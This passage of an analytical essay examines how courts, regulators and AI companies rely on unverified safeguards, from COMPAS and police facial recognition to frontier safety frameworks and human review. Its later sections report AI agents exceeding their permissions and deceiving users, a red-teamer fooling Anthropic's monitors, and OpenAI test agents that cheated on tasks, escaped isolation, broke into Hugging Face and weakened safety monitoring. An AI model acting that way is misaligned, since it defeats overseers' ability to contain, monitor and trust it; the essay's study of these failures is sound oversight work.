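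One of the warnings, which told judges that COMPAS compared offenders with a national sample, was already partly out of date when the court issued it. In its memo *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections told staff that new assessments would compare offenders with people in Wisconsin from 25 January 2016. The change did not apply to earlier assessments. It was also not the validation study the justices had in mind, because norming ranks a person against a comparison group, while validation checks whether people with high scores go on to commit more crimes. The justices wanted the warnings updated regularly and the tool monitored constantly, but they made nobody responsible for either.

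### Facial recognition in Wales and London

Police in England and Wales use live facial recognition to scan people's faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged its use by South Wales Police. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal asked what the police had done to check such a system, and ruled in his favour on several grounds. One was that the rules did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist and set no criteria for where they could use the cameras, as Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues recount.

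Another ground was the equality duty, which obliges public authorities to consider how their work might discriminate. The judges found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not disclose the software's training data. The judges understood this but held that it did not release the police from their own duty. The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard but did not think it was enough, since people also make mistakes.

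The judges did not find that the software was biased. Nobody could have shown it from the force's own records, because the system deleted the faces of people who did not match the watchlist. Ten false alerts for black passers-by would be a rate of 1% if 1,000 had walked past the cameras and 0.1% if 10,000 had, and the police did not know how many had. Deleting the faces was a privacy safeguard, but it prevented anyone from checking for bias in ordinary use. A separate test could avoid this problem, and the National Physical Laboratory later ran one for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It reported in 2023 that differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at the setting it recommended. At lower settings, which accept weaker matches, black people were more likely to be wrongly matched. If the police had relied on the manufacturer's assurance, they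 might not have known that these differences depended on the setting.

In both *Loomis* and *Bridges*, a manufacturer's secrecy made a claim hard to test. This counted against the defendant in Wisconsin, because he had to show that using the score had wronged him, and against the police in Wales, because they had a legal duty to check the claim.

The High Court's next ruling on the technology, in April 2026, was much more favourable to the police. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system had matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey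 (2026) considered the version that the force adopted in September 2024, after the mistake.

According to the High Court of Justice's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The judges disagreed because the policy allowed only three kinds of deployment, set criteria for watchlists and locations, and required senior officers to authorise each use. Before every deployment, someone also had to assess whether it was proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The judges considered this assessment, together with the possibility of refusing or changing a deployment, a real and effective safeguard. The summary does not mention how often officers had refused or changed one.

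The claimants had offered reports by an expert, Professor Utley, on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, but the judges refused to admit them. The refusal was understandable, because the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or invoked the equality duty that decided part of *Bridges*. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges' remark that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The remaining question was whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and judges can largely answer that by reading them. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) concludes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. For example, the case could not settle whether officers follow the policy or how often the system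 leads them to stop the wrong person. In *Facial recognition fight*, Big Brother Watch has appealed for donations to take the case further.

### Anthropic's guardrails for song lyrics

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the two sides agreed on a safeguard and the court made the agreement binding. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had infringed their copyright in song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. Part of it would have required Anthropic to keep the "guardrails" it had already introduced to stop its chatbot, Claude, from reproducing lyrics. At the hearing, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides reach an agreement on the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024).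 She signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails in its current models and apply them consistently to new ones. Anthropic may change them as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". While the case lasts, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing if they find that the guardrails aren't working. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in detail, stating how and when it will fix the problem, or that it doesn't intend to. The publishers can also ask the court to step in quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement.

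The agreement does not require Anthropic to test the guardrails or report on them, and it includes no figure for how well they worked in January 2025. Without a baseline, it would be hard to prove that a change had "materially" weakened them. The publishers must therefore notice any breach themselves. They are much better placed to do so than a victim who never learns of a private image, because they own the lyrics, know them well, and can ask Claude for them at any time. But their requests show only what a determined tester can get. Anthropic's records of what users asked and what Claude answered would show how often ordinary users get lyrics and what tricks they use.

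The lack of those records soon hurt the publishers' case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Lee dismissed their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users, but allowed them to try again. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she found that the publishers had not shown that users generated copies of their lyrics, or that Anthropic knew or had reason to know about it. The publishers rewrote the claims, and in October 2025 she let them proceed. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so neither ruling establishes whether the guardrails work.

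### Policies as evidence of compliance

Sociologists of law have a theory of why courts might accept a safeguard's existence as proof that it works. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examines how American judges treat employers' grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. Employers adopt these measures partly to show that they obey anti-discrimination law. As the measures spread, managers and lawyers come to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer, and eventually judges do too. Organisations thereby help define what counts as compliance with the law meant to constrain them, a process the paper calls "legal endogeneity".

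One test of the theory used a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It distinguished judges who mentioned an employer's policy or treated it as relevant from judges who deferred to it, inferring fair treatment from the policy without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little clout, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on features of the organisation that they could not observe directly, as would also be the case with a filter inside a chatbot.

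The follow-up *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reports that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred uncritically. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors is related to the odds of an outcome. The two articles draw on the same data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The link could also run the other way, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its policy to support the ruling. And employers with good procedures may discriminate less, in which case some of the deference led to the right result. None of these cases involved AI.

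The theory fits *Loomis* fairly well, except that the court itself invented the structure it then relied on. It fits *Thompson* less well, because the judges' task was to assess the wording of the policy. *Bridges* is a counterexample. The judges were shown a manufacturer's assurance and a human check, but they still asked what the police had done to find out about bias.

Judges can reasonably reply that they decide each case on the evidence before them. If they gathered their own evidence on facial recognition, neither side could challenge it properly. They have no engineers, and a judge who misreads a validation study may do more damage than one who admits to not understanding it. They also usually have no further contact with the system after the case ends.

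But the court in *Loomis* could have avoided some of its ignorance about COMPAS. Northpointe asked to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court refused without comment. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem" and that it "needed all the help it could get". Northpointe had an obvious financial interest, as she acknowledged, but judges routinely allow for self-interest when they weigh evidence.

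### How courts can test a premise

The test for expert evidence is the most familiar tool. Stafford Rosenbaum's *When AI Provides Courtroom Expertise* explains that Wisconsin judges admit expert testimony at trial only if it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail this kind of test. The justices did not consider the point, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A court could therefore use COMPAS in sentencing him even though it might not have been admissible at his trial. Legislators or courts could extend the test to sentencing, but a hearing on the same program in every case would be wasteful. One thorough hearing, repeated when the program changes, would provide most of the benefit.

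Abrahamson would have required every sentencing judge to explain on the record the risk tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. Judges could end up copying the same explanation from one case to the next, but the requirement would also give appeal courts and researchers explanations to compare across hundreds of sentences.

Courts can also order a company to disclose what its system produced. In the New York copyright litigation that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but that would still leave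 2,000 that did. The irrelevant ones are useful too, because calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces an article requires the total number of conversations. In the Concord case, a magistrate judge likewise ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of several million prompts and answers.

Disclosure lets a newspaper's lawyers read users' conversations without the users' consent, and removing names does not remove everything that might identify them. It also requires that someone has sued and that the logs still exist. The lawyers usually see the logs under a confidentiality order, so both sides can learn how often a safeguard fails without anyone else finding out, especially if they settle.

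A court can order a party to measure whether a safeguard keeps working. American judges have supervised prisons and school districts for years at a time, often through a court-appointed monitor, though such supervision is expensive. Regulators have used similar terms, as in the Federal Trade Commission's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its facial recognition. The Concord agreement already gives the court power to enforce it. The agreement could also have required Anthropic to run a few hundred requests for lyrics each month, drawn at random from the publishers' catalogues, and to report how many got past the safeguard. The results would have given both sides a baseline, and the publishers would not have had to discover any decline themselves.

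## What do AI companies take on trust about their own safeguards?

Companies make most decisions to release their new AI models without review by a court or regulator. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards a company will require at each level of model capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts six more companies that had promised a framework but not published one.

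A framework makes a company commit before it knows how its next model will perform, which is better than deciding each case under launch pressure. But the company still writes the standard, runs most of the tests and makes the decision, and every delay costs it money.

### From a capability to a release

The process usually starts with a capability threshold, a description of the abilities that would make ordinary safeguards inadequate. For the chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry, the threshold might be giving a novice substantial help with a chemical weapon. Staff test whether the model reaches the threshold, often with some safeguards turned off, because a filter would hide what the model can do. If it does, the company has to add stronger safeguards, which might include filters on questions and answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to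 run a copy without any filter. Testers then try to get past the safeguards. Staff write up the results, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the argument to senior people for approval.

Stelling and colleagues describe how two companies had organised this last step by 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. They made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed similar reports and advised the company's leaders, who could also decide without the group. A board committee could review the leaders' decision, and the board could reverse it.

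The tests in this process measure less than the final decision requires. A capability test shows what testers could get the model to do in the time they had. Success shows that the ability exists, but after a failure the ability may be missing, the testers may have stopped too early, or users may later find better prompts and tools. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

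A test of a safeguard has a similar limit, since it shows only how often one group of testers got past the safeguard. The company still takes the other assumptions on trust, including that staff will switch the safeguard on when they run the model internally.

The required rate is often vague as well. For models above one of its thresholds, Anthropic's 2025 policy required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help. If testers got such help in three sessions out of 100, readers of the policy could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards had passed.

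Where tests don't settle a question, a company has to rely on written argument. In its August report, Anthropic uses eight claims to assess the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some concern the model, such as the claim that it is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Others concern the safeguards, such as the claim that catastrophic harm from this kind of unknown misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

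Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The residual risk is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. This calculation works only if the safeguards would stop 60% of the harm from a model that had concealed its aims from Anthropic's tests, and such a model would probably also be unusually good at evading Anthropic's monitors. Researchers can't measure the safeguards against a model they don't know they have. The nearest substitute is a model they have trained to misbehave.

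The August report also disclosed a safeguard that hadn't worked as assumed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that flags dangerous content. The company revised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. The new rating was still no higher than "low", but the old one had relied on protection that was partly missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing mistakes it could have kept to itself, and said he would have expected some at least as bad. A company that publishes no such report may have similar gaps that outsiders never hear about.

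### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, checked how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it organises its decisions. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), giving vague promises such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm ones. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas and a second did the other, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

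Anthropic came first with 34% overall and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores that bear most directly on assumed safeguards were these:

| Commitment in the framework | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable pass mark for safeguards against misuse | 10% at most | No company set one |
| Proof that those safeguards meet the required standard | 25% | Six companies shared the best score |
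| Monitoring whether safeguards stay effective | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Six companies scored 10% or lower |
| Outsiders repeating the tests of safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | Ten companies scored 10% or lower |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

Companies generally made stronger commitments to track their models' capabilities than to check whether their safeguards still work. Anthropic had committed to testing capabilities at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power, which earned it 100% on that criterion. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but didn't commit to testing them at regular intervals. Anthropic went further for its more dangerous models, requiring staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within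 the accepted risk, and to review its performance "on a reasonable cadence". That comes close to monitoring the safeguard, but the phrase sets no deadline, so nobody outside the company can tell when a review is late.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a low score doesn't show that a company's safeguards are weak. A company would score too low if it does more than it promises, and too high if it breaks its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not its quality, and they describe their benchmark as aspirational. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

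Companies can fairly argue for keeping their promises loose, because the technology changes quickly and a precise commitment made in 2025 might require a useless safeguard in 2027. But a company that matched the best commitment its competitors had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so uncertainty about the technology only partly explains the low scores. Loose wording also makes violations harder to prove, which matters now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

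Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the study. By August it had also changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some earlier commitments in newer versions of their policies without clearly explaining why.

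### What METR found at four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what AI companies do as well as what they have promised to do. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies used them. The report focused mainly on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools.

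METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

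To assess the motive, METR collected cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 so far. In 25, an agent went beyond what it was allowed to do and tried to deceive someone about it. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 "if applied".

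The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests, selecting the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating, and took 24 from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from one OpenAI blog post, a split that mainly reflects how much each company publishes. The four companies privately shared only two cases. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

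METR also tested Anthropic's monitors by having a researcher spend weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attack in private notes. Current models do their hard thinking in a chain of thought, written reasoning that a monitor can read. METR judged that monitors reading the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, and therefore considered the monitors very hard for current models to defeat. That conclusion assumes that models keep reasoning in readable text and that someone has the monitors running.

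### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The second premise failed at OpenAI two months later, in July 2026, while the company was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to stay on, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of this.

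OpenAI itself approved the tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it explains that it gave the models fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have because it wanted to learn what they could do. It relied on isolation to contain whatever they tried. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated computers, but the agents combined weaknesses the company hadn't known about in a connected service.

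OpenAI had several chances to notice that the isolation was failing:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, through which agents could share information, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
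- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or what it meant.

By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate and get online, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July, when it detected unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting.

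The late May sighting was a near miss. The agents had shown that they could get past the isolation, but as far as OpenAI knew they had done no serious harm, and the company had time to fix the problem. However, the people who later had to decide whether to restart the tests didn't have the same information as the people who saw it happen. The Lion Air crew took off in a similar position, because the previous day's captain had left the most important part out of the report.

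Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Inside OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. The failure of isolation therefore gave the agents an opening to interfere with monitoring, so the two safeguards were not independent.

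OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may be somewhat generous, since it concerns the monitors in use in August, and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the ones in its investigation. Still, it fits METR's conclusion from May that monitoring could catch such behaviour if it was used.

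The purpose of the tests justifies leaving out some safeguards more than others. A filter that stops a model from attacking software would defeat a test of how well it attacks software. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test, so including them might well have hidden what the model could do. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a human takes computing power and staff time to run, but it leaves the measurement largely intact.

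OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to attempts to cheat on the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some took increasing risks to find an answer. Many continued for days after they had an answer that would have passed, because they believed the grading was stricter than it was. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

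On this account, no agent needed a long-term plan to harm anyone, which is more reassuring about the agents' motives than about the safeguards. A company can't count on a model having no reason to escape its isolation, because an impossible homework problem may give it one.

OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had let the test continue. The company is also building stronger isolation and writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It paused some training and delayed its next major model, Astra.

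Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage.

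In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation.

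### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

A framework can also fail before any safeguard applies if the company misjudges whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. Such a speed-up may produce stronger models before anyone has worked out how to contain them.

In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a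 speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by the time of the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

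Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but left out the company's uncertainty, which is large compared with the distance to the threshold. METR later estimated that, in October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. The October and August estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but if the uncertainty in August was similarly wide, Anthropic could not distinguish its estimate of 1.97 from the threshold of 2.

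Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring about the risk that the threshold is meant to warn of. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

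METR's conclusions are stronger evidence when it has seen the underlying data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Reviewers who have only the report can find a gap in its argument, but they can't discover that a monitor was switched off if the company hasn't noticed it or hasn't written it down.

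On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. Anthropic could therefore act on the warning without first determining whether its research was going 1.97 times as fast or twice as fast.

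## Does human review work as approvals assume?

Human review of a system's output is among the safeguards cited most often in approvals. Wisconsin's judges are supposed to allow for the limits of COMPAS, police officers check facial recognition matches, and Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars. Each approval depends on the reviewer catching enough of the system's errors to keep the residual risk acceptable.

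To be an effective check on a program that ranks job applicants, a recruiter must be able to see when a ranking is wrong, which requires the applicant's file as well as the score, and enough time to read it. She also needs the authority to change the ranking and the willingness to use it, even when her manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list in more philosophical terms: causal power, "epistemic access", self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer must have all four to count as effective.

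The effects of shortfalls in these conditions multiply. If the recruiter has time to read half of the files properly, recognises 60% of the bad rankings among them, and overrules 90% of those she recognises, she corrects 27% of all the bad rankings (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that organisations create an illusion of control if they make reviewers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

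### What the policies require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

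The article describes what a reviewer should be able to do but does not set a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Defining when oversight is "effective" is still difficult, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing the duty about over-reliance on providers, and so neglecting design and context as causes. Context would include how many applicants a recruiter must process in an hour.

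In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. These were 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents on risk tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that a human keeps discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

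Green finds fault with all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and most of the studies he reviewed suggest they can't reliably. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. The policies that call for "meaningful" review don't define it. Several recommend explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the reviewer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

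Green argues more broadly that these policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency with doubts about an algorithm can adopt it anyway by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and can blame that person when a mistake gets through. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", not the software. By the chief's account, the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require an agency to publish evidence, before using an algorithm, that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The evidence would ideally come from experiments with the people who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

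The evidence for the second half of this argument is weaker than for the first, because policy documents can't show how often an agency would have rejected or repaired a tool if it could not have promised human review. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors and adds few of her own is still worth having if she costs little. It is dangerous, though, when an agency approves a tool on the assumption that she catches nearly all of them. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

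### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green explains that it leads to two kinds of mistake. People follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission), and fail to act because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission).

Training does not remove the tendency. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,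 against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The researchers also made half of the recommendations wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. That may exaggerate the harm, but it gave the physicians more reason to be suspicious than a tool that errs once a month would.

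Experience helps somewhat more, judging by a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. An approval that relied on these experts to catch the program's errors should have assumed that they would miss more than half, at least in this simulation.

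Human reviewers can become less effective when the AI improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence that experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when both had a higher-quality one, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". Suppose an upgrade cuts a program's error rate from 10% to 4%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The error rate after review still falls, but only from 4% to 3.2%. If the approvers had assumed the reviewer would still catch 60% of the errors, they would have expected 1.6%.

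### Selective overruling

Reviewers can also overrule a system selectively, accepting outputs that fit their own preferences and rejecting others, whether or not the outputs are correct. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested how selective overruling interacts with biased advice.

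The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose did well. About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" program that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

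The professionals followed the two programs about equally often. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic program still influenced the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic program discriminated against women. The fair program removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with a program as without one.

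The experiment paid participants for picking good performers, and most would have earned more by following either program every time, so those who went along with the generic program were doing what they were paid to do. Recruiters face a similar conflict at work, and participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Everyone with the generic program had received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect, but it wasn't enough.

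Some reviewers do overrule well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that a subset of judges in another did better than the algorithm. But Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. To tell a good reviewer from a bad one, an approver needs to know what share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrules, and what share of correct ones. Automation bias leads reviewers to overrule fewer wrong outputs, and selective overruling can lead them to overrule more correct ones.

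### When review helps

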